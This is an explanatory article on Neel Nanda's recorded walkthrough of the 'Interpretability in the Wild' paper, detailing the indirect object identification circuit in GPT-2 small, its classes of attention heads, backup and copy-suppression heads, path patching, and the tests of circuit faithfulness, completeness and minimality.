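# Neel Nanda's Recorded Walkthrough of the "Interpretability in the Wild" Paper

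## The recording, its speakers and the task it explains

*A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild* is a two-part video that the researcher Neel Nanda posted on 7 November 2022. In it, he goes through a paper, then six days old, with three of its five authors. The paper is in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a neural network computes internally, done by reverse engineering its parts. It concerns one behaviour of a small language model, GPT-2 small. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary" rather than "John".

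*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains this behaviour by a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that is responsible for it. The circuit contains 26 attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. All five authors worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory in Berkeley, California. The title says "in the wild" because GPT-2 small learned the behaviour in ordinary training on web text and was not built to do it. According to the authors, most earlier work had either explained simple behaviours in small models or described complicated ones in larger models only in general terms.

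*Interpretability in the Wild* later appeared at ICLR 2023, a machine learning conference, and the number of heads is 28 in that version's abstract instead of 26. Variengien recommends the preprint as the up-to-date text, and Nanda also gives 26 in his post.

Part 1 of the video runs for about 57 minutes and covers the paper's high-level themes and what the four speakers find most interesting about it. Part 2, for viewers who want more, runs for about an hour and 46 minutes. In it, the group reads through the paper together and discusses how the circuit works and how the authors found it. Nanda does not appear on screen because of technical problems during filming. He trimmed the footage himself but was not sure the editing was worth the trouble. In TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook in which he retraces the paper's main findings in code, he calls the video his interview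 with the authors.

Nanda was between jobs. He had studied at Cambridge and then worked with Chris Olah at the AI company Anthropic on reverse engineering transformers, the type of network GPT-2 is. When Filan (2023) interviewed him for the podcast AXRP, he was doing independent research, producing resources to help the field grow, and about to join DeepMind. The guests were also early in their careers. Kevin Wang is the paper's first author. Conmy lists an undergraduate mathematics degree at Trinity College, Cambridge, from 2019 to 2022, followed directly by time at Redwood. Alexandre Variengien had started an internship there in August 2022, after a master's in computer science split between Lyon and Lausanne. The other two authors, Buck Shlegeris and Jacob Steinhardt, do not take part.

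Nanda had several connections to the paper. Wang and colleagues thank him for feedback, listing him first among eleven people. Their code builds on his software library, EasyTransformer, and they take their notation for attention heads from a 2021 paper he co-wrote at Anthropic. The recording is therefore best taken as a sympathetic reading rather than an independent review.

Nanda said he made the walkthrough partly for a selfish reason, to understand the paper better, and he hoped it would help others too. He thought it worth the effort because the circuit was "maybe the third example of a well understood circuit in a real model". A "real" model here is one trained on ordinary text, as opposed to a toy network built for study. Nanda does not list the other two examples, and the "maybe" suggests a rough count, but the remark conveys how little of this work existed in late 2022. "Interpretability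 in the Wild" describes its own explanation as, to its authors' knowledge, the largest end-to-end attempt of its kind, and openly acknowledges that gaps in their understanding remain.

### How GPT-2 small produces a prediction

GPT-2 small is the smallest of a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. Even in 2022 it was orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models. Like them, it does one thing: it takes a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. The text enters as tokens, which are common words or fragments of words, and for every token in its vocabulary of about 50,000 the model produces a score, the logit. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. If $z_a$ is the logit of token $a$, then

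$$p(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability, but the probability of any one token also depends on the scores of all the others.

The residual stream connects the model's input to its output. It is a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. In GPT-2 small, each vector has 768 numbers and starts as the sum of two vectors, one for the token and one for its position in the text. The model then applies 12 layers in order. After the last layer, a normalisation step and a final matrix, the unembedding, convert the vector at the last position into logits.

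Because the final vector is a sum of contributions from the model's components, a researcher can measure how much each component contributed to the score of "Mary" and how much to the score of "John". In the TransformerLens notebook, Nanda recommends starting at the output and working backwards, because training optimises the output directly, so its meaning is clear.

Each of the 12 layers has 12 attention heads, for a total of 144. Only the heads can move information between positions, and each head's work has two parts.

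- Where to read from. At each position the head forms a query, and it compares this with a key at every position up to and including the current one. The comparison yields a set of weights that add up to one, the attention pattern. A single matrix, the QK matrix, determines which pairs of positions match.
- What to copy. The OV matrix determines what the head takes from the positions it attends to, and what it writes into the residual stream at the current position.

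Leaving out normalisation and constant terms, the head's output at position $t$ is

$$h_t = \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, W_{OV}\, x_s$$

where $x_s$ is the residual stream at position $s$ and $A_{t,s}$ is the weight that the head at $t$ gives to $s$. Suppose a head at the final "to" puts a weight of 0.9 on "Mary". It then adds to the stream at "to" nine tenths of whatever its OV matrix extracts from the vector at "Mary". If the matrix extracts the identity of the name, the head has in effect copied "Mary" to the place where the model makes its prediction. The two matrices are separate, so it takes separate evidence to establish where a head reads from and what it does with what it finds there.

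Researchers refer to heads by layer and number, counting both from zero, so "9.6" is the seventh head in the tenth layer. Each layer also contains an MLP, a small network that processes the vector at each position separately. Wang and colleagues left a detailed study of the MLPs' role to future work.

Wang and colleagues treat the whole model as a graph whose nodes are the terms of its computation, such as heads, neurons and embeddings, and whose edges are the interactions between them. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. In their case, a node is a head at a particular word position, since the same head may matter at one word and be irrelevant at another. To find out what a circuit does by itself, they switch off every head outside it by replacing the head's output with an average over a set of reference sentences, then read the resulting logits.

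This is a coarser notion of a circuit than the one Olah and colleagues introduced in 2020, where the nodes were features, or meaningful directions in the model's internal vectors. A circuit of heads shows which heads are involved and how they connect, but it may not show exactly what passes between them.

### Indirect object identification

The authors call the behaviour indirect object identification, or IOI: ending a sentence with the name of the person who receives something, not the person who gives it. Four positions in the sentence recur throughout their analysis:

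| Label | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| IO | the recipient's name | "Mary" |
| S1 | the giver's first mention | the first "John" |
| S2 | the giver's second mention | the second "John" |
| END | the last word before the prediction | the final "to" |

"IO" stands for indirect object and "S" for subject. The authors picked the task because it has some linguistic meaning and because a short rule solves it: output whichever of the two names is not the subject of the last clause. This let them say in advance what a correct explanation would have to account for, which is rarely possible for language model behavior.

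"Interpretability in the Wild" used 15 sentence templates, with blanks for names, a place and an object, to study the behaviour across many examples. The names came from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words. Every filler was a single token, so each role always fell at the same position within a template. Each template also came in two orders, one with the giver's name first and one with the recipient's. If both orders were equally common, a model that always repeated whichever name appeared first would be right only about half the time.

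The templates are looser than the formal description of the task. Wang and colleagues describe an IOI sentence as a dependent clause followed by a main clause in which the subject gives something to the other person. Only five of the 15 templates open with a dependent clause, and most of the others are two separate sentences. In two templates nobody gives anything; the pair have a long argument, and afterwards one "said to" the other. All 15 introduce two people together and name one of them again before the blank. The evidence for the circuit is about this pattern of names, and it would be a stretch to treat it as an account of how GPT-2 small handles indirect objects in general.

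Wang and colleagues use two measures of performance. The logit difference is the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the wrong one. The IO probability is the probability the model gives the correct name as the next word. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and scored the correct name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The mean IO probability was only 49%.

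These last two figures measure different things. The 99.3% compares only the two names, while the 49% is the correct name's share of the probability across the whole vocabulary, which includes many other words that would also fit. John might give a drink to "the" bartender, to "them", or to "his" brother. In a close variant of the sentence from Nanda's TransformerLens notebook, where John gives away a bottle of milk, GPT-2 small puts 70% on "Mary", 4.7% on "the", 4.5% on "John" and 4.1% on "them", with the rest spread thinly over other words. "Mary" is about 15 times as likely as "John", but nearly a third of the probability goes to words other than "Mary". In a sentence that allows more alternatives, the correct name could easily fall to 49% and still be far more likely than the wrong one.

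The logit difference has a direct reading in terms of such ratios. In the softmax formula both names share the same denominator, which cancels when one divides one probability by the other:

$$z_{IO} - z_S = \ln \frac{p(IO)}{p(S)}$$

A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one, since $e^{3.56} \approx 35$. The 3.56 is an average of logarithms, so 35 is the geometric mean of the ratios, and many sentences lie far from it. The notebook's eight test sentences average 3.55, close to the paper's figure, but range from 1.7 to 5.8. The difference is 1.7 when Sid gives Dan an apple and 5.3 when the only change is that Dan gives it to Sid.

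Part of that spread is unrelated to the task. Some names are more common than others, and Nanda reports that a constant term near the end of the network raises the logit of "John" by 1 relative to "Mary" regardless of the sentence. He cancels such effects by running every sentence twice, swapping the two names' roles the second time. Wang and colleagues draw their names at random, which averages these effects out over many examples.

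Most of the paper's experiments use the logit difference, for good reason. Completing the sentence takes several abilities, including recognising that a person should come next and deciding between a name and a pronoun. Subtracting one name's score from the other's largely removes the effects of these abilities and leaves the choice between the two people. But this also means the logit difference can miss damage to those other abilities. It would not change if an experiment stopped the model from predicting names at all but left the gap between "Mary" and "John" intact.

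A person can follow the rule easily, but it is less obvious how a stack of attention heads could. Nanda works through the difficulty in the notebook, though he admits he is "cheating somewhat" because he already knows the answer. A head at the final "to" can easily attend to earlier names and copy them, but it cannot easily count them, because a weight of 0.3 on each of two "John"s adds the same thing to the residual stream as a weight of 0.6 on a single "John". He is fairly sure that a model with one layer of attention and nothing else would fail for this reason. The repetition is much easier to detect at the second "John", where a head only has to match the current word with an earlier copy. A head in a later layer would then have to carry that information to the final "to".

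## How the circuit picks the right name

Wang and colleagues sum up what the circuit does in three steps:

1. Find all the names so far: Mary, John, John.
2. Discard any name that appears twice, here John.
3. Output the name that remains, Mary.

The heads match these steps only loosely, because no head makes a list of names. At the second "John", some heads detect that the word is a repeat. Others carry this information to the final "to", and the last ones look back over the names and copy one. "Interpretability in the Wild" sorts all 26 heads into seven classes. In the table, "S1+1" is the word after the giver's first mention ("went" in the example).

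| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 (fuzzy) | S2 | S1 |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | S1+1 | S1 |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, 5.8 and 5.9 (fuzzy) | S2 | S1+1 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | IO |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | varies |

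### Detecting the repeated name

The model detects the repetition by two routes. In the first, direct route, heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from the second "John" back to the first, and the authors believe they write the position of the first "John" into the residual stream at S2. To test the heads outside the task, the authors ran GPT-2 small on 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 again. Both heads were among the three that attended most strongly from a token to its earlier copy. Head 0.10 did not stand out on this test. On web text it mostly attends to the current word, but it attends to the earlier occurrence when the word is a repeated name. The authors did not have time to check the heads' weights, so the label "duplicate token head" rests mainly on attention patterns.

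The second route takes two steps. At "went", heads 2.2 and 4.11 attend one word back and record that the previous word was "John". At the second "John", heads 5.5 and 6.9 then attend to "went", because the word recorded there matches the current one. Researchers already knew this arrangement as an induction head, which continues repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text, the head raises the score of B when A appears again. On the doubled random sequences, heads 2.2 and 4.11 had the highest scores for attending to the previous token. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five with the strongest induction pattern, and they also raised the score of the token that came next.

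In an IOI sentence, however, predicting "went" doesn't help. The circuit instead uses the induction heads' output as a pointer to the first "John" and a sign that the name is repeated. Wang and colleagues did not investigate how the heads produce this pointer.

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues later found that head 5.5 responds after a single matching token, while its neighbour 5.1, also an induction head, responds strongly only after a longer repeated stretch. Only the name repeats in an IOI sentence, which may be why 5.5 is in the circuit and 5.1 is not.

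The two fuzzy induction heads are harder to interpret. Head 5.8 gives "went" more weight than any other word except the start token, but the weight is below 0.1. Head 5.9 also attends to words before the name. Both heads act mostly by making S2 easier for later heads to find. The authors suggest they amplify the position information from the clearer heads.

### Turning attention from John to Mary

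By layer 7, the residual stream at the second "John" (S2) encodes that this name is a repeat. The model makes its prediction at "to", so four S-inhibition heads move that information there. They put an average attention weight of 0.51 on S2, and their output at "to" changes the queries of the name mover heads in layers 9 and 10. "Interpretability in the Wild" replaced the S-inhibition heads' output, along this route alone, with their output on sentences with three unrelated names. The name movers then attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

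The name movers do the final copying. They give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59, and the more they attend to a name, the more they raise its score (the correlation is above 0.81). "Interpretability in the Wild" also tests whether they copy names in general. It passes the residual stream at a name after the first MLP through the head's OV matrix, as if the head attended only to that name, and converts the result into logits. The copy score is the share of cases in which the name is among the top five tokens. All three name movers scored above 95%, against less than 20% for an average head. "Name mover" is probably the best-supported label in the circuit, since the heads' direct effect on the output, their attention patterns and their weights all support it.

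### The position signal and the token signal

The S-inhibition heads could pass the name movers the name to avoid ("John") or the position in the sentence to avoid (where the first "John" appears). Wang and colleagues call these the token signal and the position signal.

To separate them, the authors ran the model on altered sentences and copied the four heads' outputs into a run on the original. For example, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" keeps the token signal but inverts the position signal, because John is still the repeated name but now comes first. "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" inverts both. If random names stand in for Mary and John in the original order, the position signal survives and the token signal carries no information about either of them. Three versions of the token signal and two of the position signal gave six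 logit differences:

| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The two effects nearly add up. Let $S_{pos}$ be 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and let $S_{tok}$ be 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or inverted token signal. Then

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, S_{pos} + 0.99\, S_{tok}$$

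In the original case, the formula gives 2.31 + 0.99 = 3.30, against a measured 3.55. With both signals inverted it gives −3.30, against −3.16, so the model now prefers "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". "Interpretability in the Wild" reports an average error of 7% of the original logit difference. The measured value is higher than the formula's in all six cells, by 0.28 on average, so the formula seems to be missing a small constant in favour of the correct name. The main result is that position counts for more than twice as much as the name itself.

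The position signal comes from the duplicate token and induction heads. Patching in their outputs from sentences with an altered position signal caused at least 88% of the drop in logit difference that patching the S-inhibition heads caused. Patching in their outputs from sentences with different names at the same positions had less than 8% of that effect.

It was still unclear what the signal encodes. The authors expected it to be mostly the distance between the two "John"s, since adding words at the start of the sentence had almost no effect (3.56 before, 3.57 after). Variengien put the question on a list of open problems that Nanda posted with the video.

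Kissane and colleagues, supervised by Conmy and Nanda, answered much of this question. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a layer's output down into a few active "features", each ideally with a recognisable meaning. In layer 5 they found three features whose removal noticeably lowered the logit difference. All three fire on a repeated word and depend on whether its earlier occurrence came before or after "and". On this account, the signal marks whether John came first or second in the pair of names joined by "and", rather than an absolute position or a distance.

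They then tested the idea without the autoencoders. They took the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at S2 from sentences with different names, extra text at the start and extra text between the two mentions of the giver. Only the name's place relative to "and" stayed the same. This preserved 93% of the logit difference, on a scale where setting those outputs to zero gives 0%. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", 43% remained.

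This is good evidence against the distance hypothesis. Still, 43% is well above zero, so "and" does not account for the whole signal. All 15 of the original templates also join the two names with "and", so the finding may not apply to sentences that introduce people differently. In a later reading list, *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, Nanda cautions that researchers expect the circuit to use the names' values and positions but cannot rule out that it also uses other information, such as the names' gender.

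### Backup heads and the dropout hypothesis

To check that they had not missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues switched off the three they had found, all at once. They expected the circuit to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads now had a much larger direct effect on the output, and the researchers named eight of them backup name movers.

Four of the heads in this mixed group (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave much like ordinary name movers even when those are all intact. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, one attends more to the first "John", and one attends to the second "John" and lowers its score. Heads were included if they had an effect of at least 2%, a cut-off the authors admit was arbitrary.

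The backup heads explain only part of the recovery. The two negative name movers, which normally lower the score of "Mary", also lowered it less after the knockout. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues later attributed 39% of the compensation to these two heads in *Copy Suppression* (2023).

The model has backup parts even though none of its parts are switched off in normal use. Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it does not depend on any one of them. If so, models trained without dropout should lack backups.

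An early check was GPT-Neo, which is the same size as GPT-2 small and, as far as those discussing the video recalled, was trained without dropout. Conmy mentions in the walkthrough that it seems to have some backup heads anyway. An experiment reported in the same discussion used repeated random tokens, on which four heads in layer 6 show the induction pattern. Removing head 6.1 made the model's predictions worse, while removing the other three made them better. But once 6.1 was gone, removing those three made the predictions worse, so they had apparently begun to help. The experimenter had the impression that heads do compensate without dropout, but less.

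Stronger evidence came from McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*. They studied a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla that was trained without any dropout. When they removed whole attention layers while the model completed factual statements, later layers compensated. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, this restored about 70% of the lost score. They write that the result disproves the dropout hypothesis. They conjecture that training may occasionally break parts of a network by accident, which would reward robustness in the same way.

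"Disproves" is right if the claim is that self-repair requires dropout. But none of these experiments compares copies of GPT-2 small trained with and without dropout, so dropout may still have strengthened that model's backups. The weaker compensation in GPT-Neo is consistent with that possibility.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) compared individual heads' direct contributions to the correct token's score on ordinary text with the drop in that score when they removed each head. If a head contributes 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, later parts of the model have repaired 0.3. They found this repair in models of several families and sizes, including the Pythia models, which McDougall and colleagues describe as trained without dropout. The repair was incomplete on average and varied widely from one token to the next.

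Some of the repair is simple arithmetic and doesn't require any component to "take over". Before producing logits, the model divides the final vector by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the vector shorter, so the division scales up everything that is left. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect.

They also offer a more speculative explanation for the rest, the iterative inference hypothesis. Perhaps many heads can do the same job, and the earliest one whose input shows the job still undone does it and in effect marks it as finished. This fits two observations about the backup heads. They move names on more general text, and they start to do so in IOI sentences when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. If this is correct, "backup" describes the heads' situation in these sentences more than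 their purpose. The hypothesis does not cover the whole circuit, because other heads do not seem to compensate in this way for previous token heads or induction heads.

### Negative name movers and copy suppression

The other surprise was that two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, work against the right answer. They attend to names as the name movers do, but they lower the score of the name they attend to. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the heads' output, the copy score was 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. They speculated that these heads help the model hedge, since training heavily penalises confident wrong predictions.

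McDougall and colleagues, with Nanda as main supervisor, studied what head 10.7 does across ordinary text. They call its main role copy suppression. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its score, which leaves more probability for "war". In an IOI sentence, the same mechanism lowers the score of the correct name, because the name movers predict "Mary" and "Mary" appears earlier in the text. This also explains why the negative heads have less effect after the name movers are knocked out, since there is less copying to suppress.

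The evidence is unusually thorough for a single head. The head's weights indicate that, for 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token puts it among the ten whose scores fall the most. The researchers also built a simplified version of the head that could attend only to tokens the model was already predicting and could only lower the scores of those tokens. It kept 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. One question on Variengien's list was whether negative heads ever help predict the next token. Head 10.7 does on ordinary text, where it lowers the model's overall error.

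The hedging guess could still be right, because copy suppression describes what the head does, while hedging was a guess about why training produced it. McDougall and colleagues found that 10.7 and two other negative heads make the model less overconfident, while most heads have the opposite effect. They caution that this may be incidental, and that the head may instead have formed to correct naive copying by early layers or to offset a side effect of GPT-2's use of one matrix for both reading and predicting tokens.

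Newer models may do more of this kind of correction. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, even when no part of the model has been removed. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, but the study measured whole layers, so this doesn't rule out suppression by single heads such as 10.7.

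### What the paper left unexplained

Wang and colleagues ran a few knockouts on the MLPs but otherwise left their role open. Knocking out the first MLP reverses the sign of the logit difference. Knocking out any other single MLP has little effect, but knocking out all the later ones together lowers the logit difference to −1.1. They also could not fully explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. If an extra sentence mentions Mary a second time, these heads attend to that mention as well as to the second "John".

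In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) partly address both gaps by studying sentences that GPT-2 small gets wrong. The 26-head circuit reproduced only 14% of 225 such errors. Adding 63 more combinations of head and position raised this to 75%, and the researchers traced how the 137 newly reproduced errors arose.

One cause was the object in the sentence. Information about a word such as "bone" changes the signal that the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers, which then copy the wrong name. Inserting only this changed signal into the original circuit produced the wrong answer in 120 of the 137 cases. Replacing the information about the object with information about "snack" restored the right name in 107, though the researchers cannot say which property of the object matters.

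The other cause is at the recipient's name, "Mary", where five heads in the first layer and later MLPs alter the keys that the name movers use to attend to it. This change alone reproduced 35 of the errors. Wang and colleagues had set these keys aside because they thought them unlikely to contain much information about the task.

### The same task in other models

A first look at GPT-2 medium suggested that its heads would not match the circuit's one for one. A few heads again had most of the direct effect on the output, but not all of them attended to the two names. On the list Nanda posted, Conmy says that GPT-Neo solves the task by combining MLPs, while a set of models trained at Stanford all seem to solve it the same way as each other.

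Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looked for what models share at a coarser level, using three sizes of GPT-2 along with LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5, the largest with 32 billion parameters. All six models perform the task through small subspaces of the residual stream at two positions, S2 (the second "John") and END (the final "to"). A single linear map links the two positions and transfers between model families. This fits the circuit's route from S2 to END, but it does not show that the larger models have the same seven classes of heads.

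The wording of the task also matters. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports circuits for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In one set of results, a circuit found on sentences with the recipient's name first scored 0.87 on those sentences but 0.54 on sentences with the giver's name first. A circuit found on sentences with the giver's name first scored above 0.9 on both kinds.

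At the other extreme, *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) reduces the task to ruling out the wrong name and studies it in very small models. According to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), two heads can be enough in such a setting, with one adding up the signals from the names and the other suppressing the wrong name.

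## Path patching and the tests of the circuit

A head can attend to "Mary" without affecting the prediction, so attention patterns alone could not establish the roles described above. Most of the evidence comes from interventions, in which researchers change part of the model's computation while it runs and measure the effect on the output.

### Switching heads off and swapping their outputs

The simplest intervention is zero ablation, which sets a head's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because zero is an arbitrary value. If a head adds roughly the same vector on every sentence, later layers may depend on that vector, and deleting it can damage computations unrelated to the names.

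Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of reference sentences. This averages out information that varies across the set but keeps information common to all the sentences. An average over IOI sentences would therefore still carry the information that a name occurs twice. To avoid this, "Interpretability in the Wild" fills the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Kevin gave a drink to", so that no name repeats and there is no single right answer. It also averages within each template separately, so that a given position always has the same grammatical role.

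Mean ablation still keeps the information that a name should come next. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, conclude that the type of ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation requires a circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, while mean ablation only requires it to choose between names, which is what the 26 heads explain.

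Activation patching replaces a head's output with its output on another specific sentence, and everything after it responds as usual. "Interpretability in the Wild" uses this to separate the position signal from the token signal. The method measures a head's effect through every route, including any reaction by backup heads.

### Path patching in four passes

Path patching restricts the change to chosen routes from one head, the sender, to chosen receivers. Suppose the sender is head 8.6 at the final "to", and the receiver is the query of head 9.9 at the same word. The aim is to measure how much 8.6 matters through its influence on where 9.9 attends. This takes four runs of the model:

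1. Run the model on the sentence with three unrelated names and record every head's output.
2. Do the same on the original sentence.
3. Run the original sentence again with every head frozen at its output from the second run, except 8.6, which gets its output from the first. The MLPs and normalisation steps recompute as usual. Save the query that 9.9 would now form.
4. Run the original sentence once more, replacing only 9.9's query with the saved one. Everything after that responds normally.

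The drop in logit difference from the ordinary run to the fourth run measures how important the route is. Wang and colleagues averaged this drop over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

Freezing the other heads blocks indirect paths through them. It makes no difference for this pair, because there is no attention layer between 8.6 and 9.9. If the sender were head 7.9, a change in its output could alter 8.6's output, which could then alter 9.9's query, and freezing 8.6 would block that path. The fourth run is necessary in either case, because head 8.6 also writes to the residual stream that other name movers read, and in that run they still receive its original output. The MLPs are never frozen, so a "direct" effect here can pass through MLPs but not through other attention heads.

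An invented example shows how path patching differs from activation patching. Suppose head X adds 2 to the logit difference directly and 1 more by helping head Y copy the right name, and both contributions disappear on the three-name sentence.

| Intervention on X | Drop in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | 3 |
| Path patching from X to the output | 2 |
| Path patching from X to Y | 1 |

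Real effects rarely add up this neatly. If losing X also caused a backup head to contribute 1.5, activation patching would show a drop of only 1.5, while path patching from X to the output would still show 2 because it keeps the backup head frozen.

Like Nanda in his notebook, the authors found it easiest to start at the output, where the meaning of a change is clear, and work backwards. After finding the name movers, they used those heads' queries as the next receivers, which led them to the S-inhibition heads. They then used the S-inhibition heads' values as receivers. A search starting from the input would be harder to direct, because a head in the first layer has 132 heads in later layers that could read its output, and its effect on any one of them reveals little about the task until the later head's role is known.

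The disadvantage of a backward search is that it covers only the branches the researchers decide to follow. They didn't follow the name movers' keys, for example, which later turned out to matter for some of the model's errors.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the finished circuit, Wang and colleagues defined $F(C)$ as the average logit difference when a circuit $C$ runs with every head outside it mean-ablated. $F(M)$ is the same quantity for the whole model. A circuit is faithful if the two are close:

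$$|F(M) - F(C)| = 0.46$$

Since $F(M)$ is 3.56, the circuit keeps 87% of the model's logit difference.

This is a good score, but a much smaller circuit does better, with a gap of only 0.1. "Interpretability in the Wild" builds this "naive" circuit from the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, the previous token heads, two induction heads and two duplicate token heads. It has 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit, and leaves out the backup and negative name movers. Faithfulness alone therefore can't show that a circuit includes everything the model uses.

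"Interpretability in the Wild" explains the problem with an imaginary model with two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, running in parallel and joined by an OR, so either one is enough to produce the answer. A researcher who finds only $C_1$ will get a perfect faithfulness score but miss half of the mechanism. If the researcher then removes $C_1$ from both the explanation and the model, the explanation is empty, but the model still works because it has $C_2$.

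Completeness generalises this check. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, removing $K$ should affect the circuit and the model alike, so the following gap should be small:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so "Interpretability in the Wild" sampled them in three ways. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads produced only small gaps. The third method was a greedy search, which repeatedly drew ten random heads from those still in the circuit and removed the one that widened the gap most. This produced gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the logit difference the circuit is supposed to explain.

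The sets that the greedy search found were hard to interpret. One consisted of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. The naive circuit failed even when heads were removed at random or a whole class at a time, but under the greedy search the naive and full circuits had similarly large gaps. The full circuit's 26 heads therefore account for the model's redundancy better than the naive circuit's 13, but still incompletely.

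The same OR structure affects the search for a circuit. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider two components joined by an OR. If a researcher corrupts either one while the other is intact, the output doesn't change, so both look irrelevant. Restoring either one in a corrupted run reveals its effect. With an AND, corrupting works better than restoring. Wang and colleagues' path patching corrupts components, so it is poor at detecting parts that can substitute for each other.

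Minimality asks whether every head in the circuit is needed. For each head $v$, the authors looked for a set $K$ of other heads such that removing $v$ as well makes a large difference:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

Every head scored at least 1% of the model's logit difference, and some scored far higher. Removing 5.5 after the other three induction heads cut the logit difference from 2.12 to 0.97, a drop equal to 32% of the full model's logit difference. Removing backup head 9.0 lowered it only slightly, from 0.45 to 0.41, and only after the name movers and negative heads had also been removed.

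This is the easiest of the three tests to pass. A head needs only one favourable $K$, the threshold is low, and because the test uses an absolute value, a head also passes if removing it improves the result. Name mover 9.6 passed this way. With the other two name movers gone, removing it raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

### Sentences that repeat both names

"Interpretability in the Wild" also used the circuit to predict where the model would fail. If GPT-2 small finds the giver by detecting a repeated name, repeating the recipient's name as well should confuse it. The paper tested this by inserting a sentence about the recipient, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the giver's second mention. The control was a sentence about the giver instead.

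| Sentences | Logit difference | Probability of the right name | Wrong name scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the giver | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the recipient | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The control shows that the extra sentence is not itself the problem. The prediction succeeded, but it is limited evidence for the detailed circuit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the examples are simple enough that someone could have found them without the circuit, given enough effort. The prediction also requires only the general idea of duplicate detection, not any of the seven classes of heads.

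The remaining 77% of cases are a puzzle too. Under the three-step rule, the model discards every name that appears twice, which here leaves none, yet the model still usually prefers the right name. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit itself on such sentences, which Wang and colleagues had not done. They used 200 sentences of each kind:

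| Mentions of the recipient | Model | Original circuit | Circuit as share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.484 | 3.119 | 90% |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 129% |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 259% |

The circuit does better than the model it is meant to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test itself. The circuit includes the duplicate token and induction heads only at the second "John". Mean ablation switches the same heads off at the second "Mary", which in effect reveals the answer, because the later heads never receive the information that "Mary" is also a repeat. S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to both repeated names in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" in the isolated circuit.

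They then searched for new circuits with path patching. The same 26 heads were enough, but the circuit needed 10 connections beyond the original 110 for sentences that mention the recipient twice, and 20 for sentences that mention the recipient three times. The new circuits recovered 77% and 78% of the model's logit difference. The researchers conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. That seems right for the heads, which keep their roles, but it is less convincing for the original circuit, whose predictions on these sentences are badly wrong.

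How the model chooses between two repeated names is still only partly clear. Both the model and the new circuit do better when the recipient's name comes first. Previous token head 2.2 attends mainly to whichever name comes first, so part of the choice may happen in that head.

### How much the scores depend on the method

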